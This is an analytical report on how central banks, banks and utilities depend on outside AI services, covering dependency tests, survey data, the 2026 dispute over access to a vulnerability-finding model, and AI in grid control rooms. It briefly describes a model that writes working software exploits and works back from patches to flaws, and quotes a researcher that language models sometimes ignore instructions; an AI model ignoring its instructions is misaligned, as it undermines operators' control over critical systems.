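# Dependence of Central Banks, Utilities and Other Critical Infrastructure on AI, and the Case for Domestic Backup Capacity

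## What does it mean for a critical institution to depend on an AI service?

In June 2026 a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. In the same year, drones damaged data centres that banks in the Gulf relied on.

An AI service consists of a model that runs on someone else's computers and the cloud and software that deliver it to the customer over a network. Central banks, electricity companies and water companies increasingly use such services, and a few firms, most of them American, supply the most capable ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind the leading models at about 90 per cent, and nearly every other country is a customer. But the harm from losing a service varies widely between customers, and a central bank or power company could lose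 a good deal of its foreign AI without the public noticing.

### Critical infrastructure and central banks

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm public safety or the economy, such as payments, electricity, water, telecommunications and hospitals. Governments define it differently. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses a list of 55 national critical functions, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* starts from the same list. Listing functions, such as supplying water, instead of companies is useful here because an institution can lose an AI tool and still perform its function.

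The consequences of an AI failure also differ by sector. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a failed model at a bank, which might send someone a needless fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power and water. This contrast is reasonable for fraud alerts at an ordinary bank, but less so for a central bank, which supports all the others.

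A central bank is a bank for banks. Commercial banks hold accounts with it, and when a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the two banks can settle the debt by moving money between those accounts. If the settlement system stops, large payments between banks are delayed. The central bank also manages the country's reserves of foreign currency and gold, issues banknotes and, in many countries, supervises commercial banks. Settlement has to work throughout the business day, whereas a supervisor can usually wait two days to read a bank's accounts. A payments outage would also be hard to work around. In a survey of 25 central banks that Tronco describes in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026), 92 per cent said offline payment options were unavailable or limited. The question was not about AI, but the same lack of alternatives would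 apply to an outage caused by an AI tool that could halt payments.

### The layers of an AI service and who can stop them

Each layer of an AI service depends on the layers beneath it, but analysts divide the layers differently. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, counts five in generative AI, from chips to applications. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) lists eight, including energy, education and cybersecurity. Seven layers are convenient for tracing an interruption.

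| Layer, from the bottom | What it supplies | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power for the chips and for the cooling that removes their heat | The grid operator; authorities that grant power and water permits; damage to the supply |
| Accelerators | Specialised chips, usually GPUs, on which large models run | The chip supplier; governments that license chip exports |
| Data centre | The building, its machines and its network links | The operator; the host government; the operator's home government; fire, flood or attack |
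| Cloud platform | Software that shares computing, storage and networking among customers | The cloud company; its home government; a technical fault |
| Model | The trained system that produces answers | For a closed model, its developer and the developer's government |
| Software | The application that connects the model to the institution's data and tasks | The vendor; a faulty update |
| Staff | People who run, check and repair the rest | Their employer, including a foreign contractor that recalls them |

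The layers that an AI service depends on can fail at different speeds. A government that blocks exports of accelerators leaves the installed ones running but delays new systems. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites Kazakhstan, whose first supercomputer ran late because of US controls on chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer. Power takes a long time to add but can be lost quickly. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes sites that draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, with racks of accelerators that air alone cannot cool once they pass roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts each. A water permit can therefore limit how much AI a region can host. A cloud platform or a closed model can become unavailable within minutes. When Google's cloud failed in October 2026, customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those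 who reported problems (King, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, 2026).

A single company can supply several of the seven layers in the table. The FSB finds that large technology companies are expanding up and down the stack and bundling chips, cloud and models, and judges that the convenience of these bundles can make it harder to switch providers. Trouble at one company, or a government's power over it, can then affect several layers at once.

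### Open and closed models, training and inference

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or licence. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. The FSB notes that closed models may confine users to the vendor's infrastructure, while a bank can store an open-weight model on its own premises and rely less on any one provider.

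Running a downloaded model can require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so running the model takes a group of accelerators working together. Smaller models need far less hardware and may be good enough for a narrow task. Downloading a model also secures only that version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a government could restrict later versions or access to the sites that distribute them, and they advise institutions to keep lawfully obtained copies and the machines to run them.

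Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. According to Cruzes, training links thousands of accelerators into what is effectively a single machine that is very hard to move, whereas operators can replicate inference at several sites if these are close enough to users. A power company that loses its AI service needs inference, possibly the same day, but does not need to train anything. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat the two separately. They see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent training at the frontier, but they think running capable models on domestically controlled machines is feasible even for countries that start with little.

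### Four tests of dependence

Whether any of this is worth paying for depends on what happens when the service goes away. Four questions separate an institution that uses an AI service from one that depends on it:

1. Does an essential function stop without it?
2. How soon?
3. Can something else take over?
4. Would the substitute fail in the same event?

Financial regulators already ask versions of these questions. The FSB defines a critical service as one whose failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. On timing, British regulators require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, and to show they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions.

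*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers the most useful scheme for classifying dependencies by what could replace the AI service. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative. If a firm has let its manual process deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible "whatever the register claims".

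The fourth question helps identify backups that look separate but are not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a weakness that several services share from a failure that spreads from one service to another. Either can disable a substitute. A second cloud contract is a good defence against the failure of the first cloud, but it does not help if both clouds offer the same closed model and the developer has to withdraw it, as customers of several platforms discovered in June 2026.

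A central bank can use an AI service without depending on it. If a foreign supplier's assistant for drafting speeches and summarising reports stops working, staff write more slowly, but no payment fails that day or that week. Staff could do the work themselves or use a rival model.

That assessment can become outdated. Shelby gives the example of a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre, which is a workable fallback until the firm cuts the centre's staff to save money. Minor tools can also create a critical dependence together. A dozen tools, none of them critical on its own, may rely on the same supplier, and all of them would fail at once if that supplier failed.

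A tool that schedules power plants is a harder case. Demand for electricity rises and falls through the day, and some large plants need hours to start, so a grid operator decides in advance which plants will run and when. If an AI service does this job and stops working, the current schedule still stands, and automatic controls correct small mismatches between supply and demand. But the operator needs a new schedule by the next day, or sooner if the weather turns or a large plant breaks down. If it has kept its older scheduling software on its own servers, and engineers who still practise with it, it can produce a workable plan that probably costs more. If it has neither, an essential function fails within about a day, even if there is a second copy of the AI tool in the same data centre.

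Pendleton and colleagues point out that the dependence goes both ways, because AI needs power and telecommunications to run. A grid operator should therefore be able to restart the grid after a blackout without an AI service that may not work until power returns.

All four tests depend on someone noticing the failure. Shelby's main worry is a model that keeps responding promptly while its answers get worse, perhaps because the supplier has changed it or the incoming data have shifted. A scheduling tool, for example, might produce plans that look normal but leave too little spare capacity. "How soon" therefore has to include the time it takes to detect the problem, and a backup that starts only when the main service stops responding would not start in this case.

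### Resident and sovereign capacity

A country that wants a substitute within reach can use computers on its own soil, but many countries have few. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres). Of these, 132 had AI accelerators, and they were in only 33 countries.

A data centre's location does not by itself show whether the host country controls it. Resident capacity means computers and models inside a country, whoever owns or controls them. Sovereign capacity means computers, models and staff that the country can keep working under its own legal and operational control. A data centre that Microsoft owns and runs in Germany is resident there but not sovereign, because Microsoft also answers to American law. States can claim authority over what happens on their territory and over what their own companies do abroad. *How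 Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far the second claim might extend. Among 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18 per cent by number but 48 per cent by investment value. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024 and projects with no identifiable operator made up more than a third of the value. A legal claim is also weaker than actual control, which depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

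American cloud companies sell "sovereign" versions of their services to address this concern. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys so that it cannot read their data, but this would not keep the service running if a government ordered Microsoft to suspend it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge such orders in court when they affect Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an implicit admission that the services remain under American jurisdiction.

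A central bank would have sovereign capacity if, for example, it ran a downloaded open-weight model on its own accelerators, in its own building, with its own engineers. No foreign company could switch that system off remotely, but the bank would still have to buy replacement chips abroad, which is why most writers treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a state may seek control of some layers while relying on foreigners for others. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) judge in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that control of every layer is structurally infeasible for almost any country. Cruzes adds that legal control can mean little without operational control, because a state may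 own the machines and have nobody able to run them.

### Political and physical interruption

A political interruption begins with a decision, such as an export order, a sanction or a government's refusal to grant a licence, and can stop the service even though the machines still work. The decision applies to the company or the model across borders, so a customer with computers on three continents can lose the service on all of them until someone changes the decision. Commercial trouble can affect the customer in much the same way, because a supplier that closes or drops a product also ends the service while the machines still work. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the leading developers as financially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn.

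Physical interruption means damage or breakdown, such as a strike on a data centre, a power failure or a cut cable. In this report, it also includes a technical fault that brings down a cloud service. It usually begins in one place and ends when engineers repair the damage or move the work elsewhere. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats continuity of computing as a national security priority for the United States, even though the country has little to fear from its own export orders.

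The two kinds of interruption call for backups in different places. A backup at home, under domestic law, is safer against a foreign government's order, but one abroad may well be safer against a missile or a regional blackout. A government that gathers its critical institutions into a single national data centre protects them from such an order but adds the risk that they all fail at once.

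## How much do central banks and the financial system rely on outside AI?

Many central banks use outside AI services, but public evidence does not show that any would have to stop settling payments if a supplier withdrew its model. Most of the tools help staff read, write, forecast or check. Commercial banks use more AI, some of it closer to payments, and few supervisors collect data showing how much those banks depend on it. Cyber defence caused the most public alarm in 2026, when European central bankers and governments spent months seeking access to an American model that could find weaknesses in their banks' software.

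### What central banks do with AI

Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, described the bank's AI tools in *The challenges posed by AI from the perspective of the central bank* (2026). In 2025 the bank, which has nearly 9,000 employees, put Microsoft's Copilot Chat assistant on every workstation, but staff may use it only with non-sensitive data. In April 2026 the bank was choosing a separate "sovereign" assistant for sensitive data. Its supervisory arm has developed Véridic, a language model that reads the information sheets for life-insurance products and sorts the products by complexity, so that supervisors can find those that pose the most risk to policyholders.

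The limit on Copilot is meant to protect confidential data, but it also reduces the harm from an outage, because staff cannot come to depend on Copilot for work they may not give it. The sovereign assistant will remove that limit, and once it can read supervisory files and work inside the bank's other software, staff may come to rely on it for more important tasks. Beau lists four risks: dependence on one supplier, foreign laws that reach into France, unilateral price rises and the loss of an essential service. Beau wants every AI tool to be "reversible and replaceable".

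Other central banks use AI across most of their work. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives examples from each function in the table below. The effects in the last column are inferences from what each task involves, because no central bank has published an account of losing one of these tools.

| Function | What the AI does | Likely effect if it stopped |
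|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimates current GDP before official figures appear; forecasts inflation | Economists go back to conventional models |
| Statistics | Flags likely errors in the data that banks report | Staff check more by hand, and publication may slip |
| Supervision | Reads documents and picks out firms or products that need attention | Reviews take longer, and some warning signs wait |
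| Payments monitoring | Flags unusual payments | Settlement continues, unless the tool can also hold payments |
| Cyber defence | Flags unusual activity on the bank's systems | Systems keep running, with a higher chance that an intrusion goes unnoticed |
| Banknote production | Forecasts demand for notes | The bank works from its last forecast and its stock of notes |

Central banks use AI for forecasting but do not depend on it. In a survey of 31 central banks, most still used traditional tools for macroeconomic analysis, and most economics departments supplemented them with machine learning or other AI, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026). If the AI disappeared, the banks would still have the older models and economists who use them regularly. This could change, because economists say AI is affecting their work more. Their average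 rating of its impact was three out of five, nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026).

Supervision shows how dependence could develop. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the ratings and data company S&P Global, interviewed officials at a central bank whose AI agent identifies risks at supervised firms and suggests what analysts should examine next. The agent cut review time from a week to less than a day. Analysts can still do the work without it, but if the bank starts staffing for one-day reviews, losing the agent would leave them with several times more work than they could handle.

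Payments monitoring comes closest to settlement. The AI tool checks payments for signs of fraud, error or attack but does not move money. If it only alerts staff, payments can continue without it, though with less scrutiny. A fault in a tool that can hold payments could delay legitimate transfers until someone bypasses it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) reports that 17 of 99 central banks and other financial authorities had piloted or fully deployed AI for monitoring payments and screening transactions. The figures do not show how many of these tools could hold a payment, or how many ran on an outside supplier's model.

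Researchers at the Bank of Canada and the BIS have tested a general-purpose ChatGPT model on a task closer to settlement. They simulated a payment system and had the model recommend how a bank should manage its cash when it was short of money and had several payments to make. Fernández and colleagues report that the model preserved cash while keeping delays small. The simulation suggests that an outside model might one day help decide when payments go out, but it does not show that any central bank relies on one now.

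Surveys also suggest that central banks are cautious about adopting AI. In a 2024 survey by the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central-bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, central banks were experimenting with generative AI to find information, write code and analyse data, but many were still in the first phase of adoption (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, 2025). A year later, more than 60 per cent of central banks surveyed by OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, said AI tools did not yet support their core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) adds that central banks keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences, and that the most advanced users worry most about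 the risks. Both surveys predate the models of 2026, and OMFIF's survey covers central banks mainly as investors of their reserves.

Not all of this AI comes from outside. More than half of the authorities in the Cambridge survey used older forms of machine learning, which an institution can often train and run on its own computers. Those tools would still work if a foreign supplier withdrew a language model.

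### Which companies supply the models

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry, and 130 central banks and other authorities. It asked whose foundation models (large general-purpose models) they used, and they could name several suppliers. Of the 615 that answered, 423 (69 per cent) named OpenAI. Among financial firms the share was 76 per cent, though that figure depends heavily on fintechs. In April 2026 PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reported that 69 per cent of respondents were "relying on" OpenAI, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports, because it measured use.

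| Supplier used | Traditional institutions | Fintechs | Central banks and other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| Google | 47% | 64% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 24% | 42% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 15% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 19% | 9% |
| No foundation model | 9% | 2% | 24% |

These answers do not show what would happen if a supplier stopped its service. A bank whose marketing team drafts emails with an OpenAI model counts the same as one that uses the model to decide which payments to block. A firm that names three suppliers may be able to move its work from one to another, or it may use each for a different task and have no replacement for any of them. The sample also has limits, since participation was voluntary, 37 per cent of the financial firms had 50 or fewer employees, and fewer than half of the authorities were central banks.

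The survey may also understate dependence on a single supplier. Subtracting the financial firms and authorities from the total leaves about 143 AI vendors that responded, and 100 of them (70 per cent) used OpenAI's models. A bank that buys a compliance tool from one of these vendors may therefore depend on OpenAI without a contract with it, and may not know that two of its tools rely on the same models and would fail together.

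Cloud services add to the concentration for some authorities. Microsoft's Azure was the most common cloud, used by 39 per cent of them, while 46 per cent used no cloud. A cloud outage would have little effect on the own systems of authorities that use none. An authority that uses Microsoft's assistant and keeps its fallback on Azure may fail the fourth test of dependence, because trouble at Microsoft could stop both.

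### Supervisors use less AI than the firms they oversee

Fernández and colleagues surveyed 174 financial firms and 148 authorities that supervise such firms about their use of generative AI. Thirty per cent of firms said they had deployed it fully, compared with 2 per cent of supervisors. Another 43 per cent of firms used it in particular teams or tasks. Among supervisors, 16 per cent had limited deployment, 16 per cent were running pilots, and 36 per cent said it did not yet apply to their work.

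Firms are ahead of supervisors in adopting AI, but the size of the gap depends on the survey question. Supervisors in the 2 per cent had to report sustained deployment with continuous improvement, a stricter description than the one for firms. The Cambridge survey, which covered all kinds of AI, found advanced adoption at 40 per cent of firms and 20 per cent of authorities, a ratio of two to one instead of fifteen to one.

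Supervisors that use little AI are less exposed if a service fails, but they may also have less experience with the tools that banks use. More than half of the 148 supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models. Lack of data is a bigger obstacle to judging dependence. PYMNTS reports that only 24 per cent of authorities in the Cambridge survey collected information on AI adoption by industry, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Most authorities therefore cannot say which banks would be harmed if a particular supplier failed.

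### How a bank's dependence reaches the central bank

Nearly all French banks and insurers now use AI, according to a survey Beau cites from the Banque de France's supervisory arm. Most of the common uses are in back offices, where an interruption delays internal work. Fraud screening is different because it can take place between a customer's instruction and the payment. In the Cambridge survey, 57 per cent of financial firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection. Among 60 vendors with products built for finance, 36 sold products that act without waiting for human approval, and 17 of those offered full autonomy. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gives transaction monitoring as an example of a task suited to such products.

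If such a screening tool stops, the bank must either send payments unchecked, which risks fraud, or hold them until staff or simpler rules can check them. Holding payments affects other banks, because each relies on incoming payments to cover outgoing ones. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B €500 million and Bank B plans to use that money to pay Bank C. If Bank A holds its payments, Bank B must find the money elsewhere or delay its own payment, and Bank C may then face the same problem.

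A central bank can respond by lending to Bank B against good collateral or by keeping the settlement system open later. These measures work well enough when one bank has a problem for a few hours. But if many banks use the same supplier, they may all hold back payments at the same time, and the central bank would have to lend to more of them for longer. Lending also doesn't repair the screening tool. Beau describes this shared reliance on the main suppliers of models as a risk to financial stability.

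Banks' use of AI could therefore cause a payments problem even if the central bank used none itself. It is unclear how likely this is. Banks screened payments with fixed rules and older statistical models long before large language models existed, and many fraud tools may still run on a bank's own computers. The evidence suggests that banks widely use AI for fraud screening, but the surveys do not show how many of these tools depend on an outside model, or how long each bank could manage without it.

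### The dispute over Mythos

In 2026 European banks wanted an AI service that most of them had never had. In April Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The company limited access to about 40 to 50 organisations, mostly large American technology companies but also a few US banks such as JPMorgan Chase. In controlled tests the model produced a working attack on its first attempt more than 83 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*.

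Anthropic repeatedly said that it restricted Mythos because attackers could misuse it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Each new user adds some risk of a leak or theft, but the restriction also meant that the banks with access could repair their systems first. By May, large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, as Insurance Journal's *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (2026) reported.

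The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, pressed for wider access to Mythos, Anthropic's AI model. Its president, Joachim Nagel, warned in April that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in European banking software, according to the OECD's *Bundesbank Warns of Cybersecurity Risks from Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). It-daily's *Banks worried* reported that another Bundesbank executive, Michael Theurer, wanted the European Commission and national governments to officially ask Anthropic, or the United States itself, for access.

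The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, focused on what banks could do without access to Mythos. In a May interview, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, called the model a "game-changer" and said that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction". He told banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had and to fix even minor flaws at once, because Mythos could combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack.

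Elderson also warned that Mythos could work backwards from a software patch to the flaw it fixes, and then attack systems that still have the flaw. Banks without the model could either gain or lose when other banks use it. If an American bank finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker releases a patch, European banks can install it too. But attackers with a similar model can use the patch to find the flaw, so a bank that takes weeks to install it may be worse off than before.

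European access to Anthropic's Mythos model widened slowly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its testing programme. Three days later Euroclear, a Belgian group that settles securities trades, confirmed that it would have access as the programme grew to 150 organisations, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). Claims that no European financial institution had access were out of date by early June. Euroclear matters more than most individual banks because many banks settle trades through it.

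The US order of 12 June then interrupted access to the newer Mythos 5. ENISA gained access only in September, three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency still did not have the latest version, 5.1.

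Ordinary euro-area banks still had no access in July, when the ECB wrote to their chief executives. The letter told them to prioritise internet-facing systems and other exposed technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Banks had to submit plans for immediate and longer-term action by 31 October, reported Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), which links the demand to the EU's existing rules on digital resilience. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* (2026) noted that the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer line.

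The four tests give a mixed result here. A bank without Mythos can still process payments, so it does not depend on the model in the way a power company might depend on scheduling software. But an attack on the bank is more likely to succeed, which makes it more likely that payments will stop later. The time available, which Elderson thought might be "very short", depends on when attackers obtain a comparable model. Older AI tools, faster repairs and information from institutions with access are partial substitutes. All of these would remain if Anthropic withdrew Mythos again, although some of the older tools may come from Anthropic or another American supplier.

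BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, is one of several European institutions helping Mistral, a French AI company, to build another substitute, a model for cyber defence. The bank signed a three-year agreement in February 2026 to use Mistral's models. The Next Web describes the project as a hedge against the failure of the EU's talks with Anthropic, and reports Mistral's argument that a somewhat weaker model is better for defenders than none. That argument is persuasive for finding known kinds of flaw, where a weaker model can still save a security team time, but less so against attackers with a model as capable as Mythos, who may find flaws that the weaker one misses. Mistral had not publicly demonstrated its model when news of the project appeared in May, so the model's value to BNP Paribas was still hard to judge.

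## How much do electricity, water and other utilities rely on AI?

Electricity companies use AI for many jobs, from forecasting demand to answering customers, but there is little public evidence that any grid would fail if a supplier withdrew a model. The AI closest to the grid's controls mostly advises people or runs on local machines. Regulators are only starting to collect details of how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission found that the extent of AI use was unclear and gave utilities 60 days to list every AI system in their operations (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). Utilities must also report on their AI twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities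 to report their AI use*).

### How a control room keeps the grid in balance

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Operators track this balance by watching the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can black out a whole region.

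Automatic equipment makes the fastest corrections. Power plants sense a change in frequency and adjust their output within seconds, while protective relays cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Control room operators work more slowly. They watch alarms, order plants to start or stop, reroute power around failed lines and, as a last resort, disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid.

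In February 2021, Texas grid operators cut off power to millions of customers as a last resort. Record cold had pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter peak and 67 in an extreme one, according to Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Many power plants had also failed in the cold. A better forecast would have given operators more warning, but it would not have brought the frozen plants back into service.

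### Where AI enters

Kroposki notes that the energy industry has used AI of some kind for decades. Most of it is used for work that people can plan hours or days ahead. Forecasting is the clearest case, because operators schedule the next day's power plants around the demand, wind and sunshine they expect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning both for these forecasts and for giving control-room staff recommendations when conditions change quickly.

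Utilities also commonly use AI for maintenance. Models analyze sensor readings from transformers, or photographs taken by drones, to identify equipment that is likely to fail. Others check measurements from the grid for signs of a fault or a cyberattack. AI can also help utilities decide when plants and lines can safely go out of service for repair.

Power companies use generative AI mainly for business tasks such as drafting messages, answering customers and helping staff find information, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory.

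Few of these uses would cause trouble quickly if they stopped. A utility that lost its maintenance model might not notice for weeks, but a missing demand forecast or plant schedule would matter by the next day. Older statistical methods can still forecast demand, but Stewart and colleagues say machine learning now often outperforms them. A grid operator that went back to the older methods would probably have to keep more spare plants running to allow for larger errors.

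### Local models and remote models

Two utilities that use AI for the same task can depend on a foreign supplier to very different degrees, based on where the model runs. A model that forecasts demand for one region is small enough to run on an ordinary server in the utility's building. Other models run inside the equipment. Stewart and colleagues describe how Itron, a smart-meter maker, is adding Nvidia processors to its platform so that meters can forecast local demand and detect faults without a central computer. Unlike a large model reached over the internet, an installed copy can keep working without its supplier, as a downloaded open-weight model can.

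Knowing the task is not always enough to tell which kind of model a utility has. Santee Cooper, a power company in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive, so even a forecast may come to rely on an outside company. Dairyland Power Cooperative instead built a private generative AI tool, VoltWrite. It also sells the tool as a service to other rural cooperatives, which then depend on Dairyland.

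Small utilities may rely more on remote AI than large ones. Stewart and colleagues say that small companies often buy ready-made products and have moved to the cloud quickly, partly because regulators watch them less closely. They also have little power to make a vendor change its product. One small utility's failure affects few people, but a fault at a vendor with dozens of small customers could disrupt all of them at once.

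Running a local model takes skilled staff, and utilities have trouble finding them. Utility Dive reported that 61 per cent of the 166 utility leaders surveyed by National Grid Partners, the investment arm of the power company National Grid, worried that a lack of AI talent would hold them back. The firm's head of investments said small language models may suit utilities better than large ones but require specialists who are in short supply. A utility that cannot hire them may buy a remote service even if it would prefer to own the model.

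### Why the adoption surveys disagree

S&P Global (2026) published survey results from staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, and the consulting firm L.E.K. surveyed energy executives worldwide for *AI Breaks Out* (2026). Deloitte, another consulting firm, surveyed American utilities about how they prepare for extreme weather, and T&D World's *Deloitte* summarises the answers.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
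|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, published March 2026 | IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies; number not given | AI "fully integrated" across the company | Generative AI 35%; AI agents 27%; rules-based AI 24%; pattern recognition 23% |
| L.E.K., carried out in 2025 | More than 300 executives in oil, gas, utilities and renewables; number of utilities not given | Utilities using AI for a particular task | Demand forecasting 62%; maintenance 53%; customer service 48% |
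| Deloitte, April 2026, from T&D World | Executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities | Pilots and deployments together | Traditional AI 100%; generative AI 68%; AI agents 38% |

The figures for generative AI, 35 and 68 per cent, are compatible because Deloitte counted even companies that were trying out a single tool, whereas S&P counted only those that said they had fully integrated the technology. Many of the other companies in the S&P survey had adopted it in particular departments.

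In S&P's results, more companies described generative AI as fully integrated than rules-based AI, which power companies have used for far longer. This is probably because the question measured how widely a technology had spread through the company. Staff across a company can use an assistant that summarises documents, and summarising was the most common general use, at 78 per cent of companies. A fault detector might be used in only one control room but matter much more. The 35 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about how the grid runs.

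L.E.K. found that 62 per cent of utilities use AI to forecast demand, while S&P, asking a similar question, reported 74 per cent. Neither publication gives the number of utilities behind its figure, so the difference may be due to chance. The sponsors also have reasons to find the subject important, because L.E.K. and Deloitte sell advice about it and S&P sells research.

Adoption figures can also include projects that later fail. Companies in the S&P survey had terminated 34 per cent of the AI projects they began in the previous year, including 9 per cent that they shut down after deployment. Those companies could evidently manage without the tools they removed, at least for now, which is some evidence against deep dependence. However, the surviving projects are more likely to be the ones staff need.

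Like the Cambridge survey of finance, these surveys measure use of AI, not dependence on it. S&P also asked where the AI came from. Forty-nine per cent of respondents had developed some of it internally, and 46 per cent had received some as an upgrade or add-on to software they already used. Such an upgrade can create a hidden dependency, as a bank's compliance tool can, so New York has good reason to ask for a full inventory.

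### What was running in control rooms in 2026

At an engineering conference in Montreal in 2026, people from three organisations described their own work with generative AI on the grid. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports what they said. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells one of the tools, so the account probably favours that tool.

The most advanced example came from CAISO, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Staff together spend about 40 hours a day reviewing them. OATI's AI agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual, but human reviewers make the decisions. Stewart and colleagues described this tool as a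 pilot in September 2025, so it moved into daily use within about a year.

If the tool stopped, staff could review the requests by hand, as they did before. They might fall behind within a day or two, but CAISO could then postpone repairs that were not urgent, and power would keep flowing. The tool is an outside service that runs in OATI's own data centres. Khuhro does not name the language models behind it, so it is unclear whether an order against a large AI developer would affect California's outage planning.

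The two other organisations were more cautious. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, warned that language models invent types of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. Out-of-date information could also lead an AI agent to a wrong answer and potentially to cascading failures. In PNNL's design, agents use conventional engineering software for calculations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, wants AI to help operators understand events and choose a response while people keep manual control. It is also exploring tools that run open-weight models on a utility's own premises, which would protect against a provider cutting off access remotely as well as against data leaks.

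This is far from 27 per cent of companies having "fully integrated" AI agents. The panel was small, and other companies may have tools they do not discuss publicly. But about 70 people from American and European utilities, grid operators and technology companies reached a similar view at a private meeting. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that they agreed the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and operators work faster. They also thought operational AI needed more caution than office tools.

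### Why AI seldom controls the grid directly

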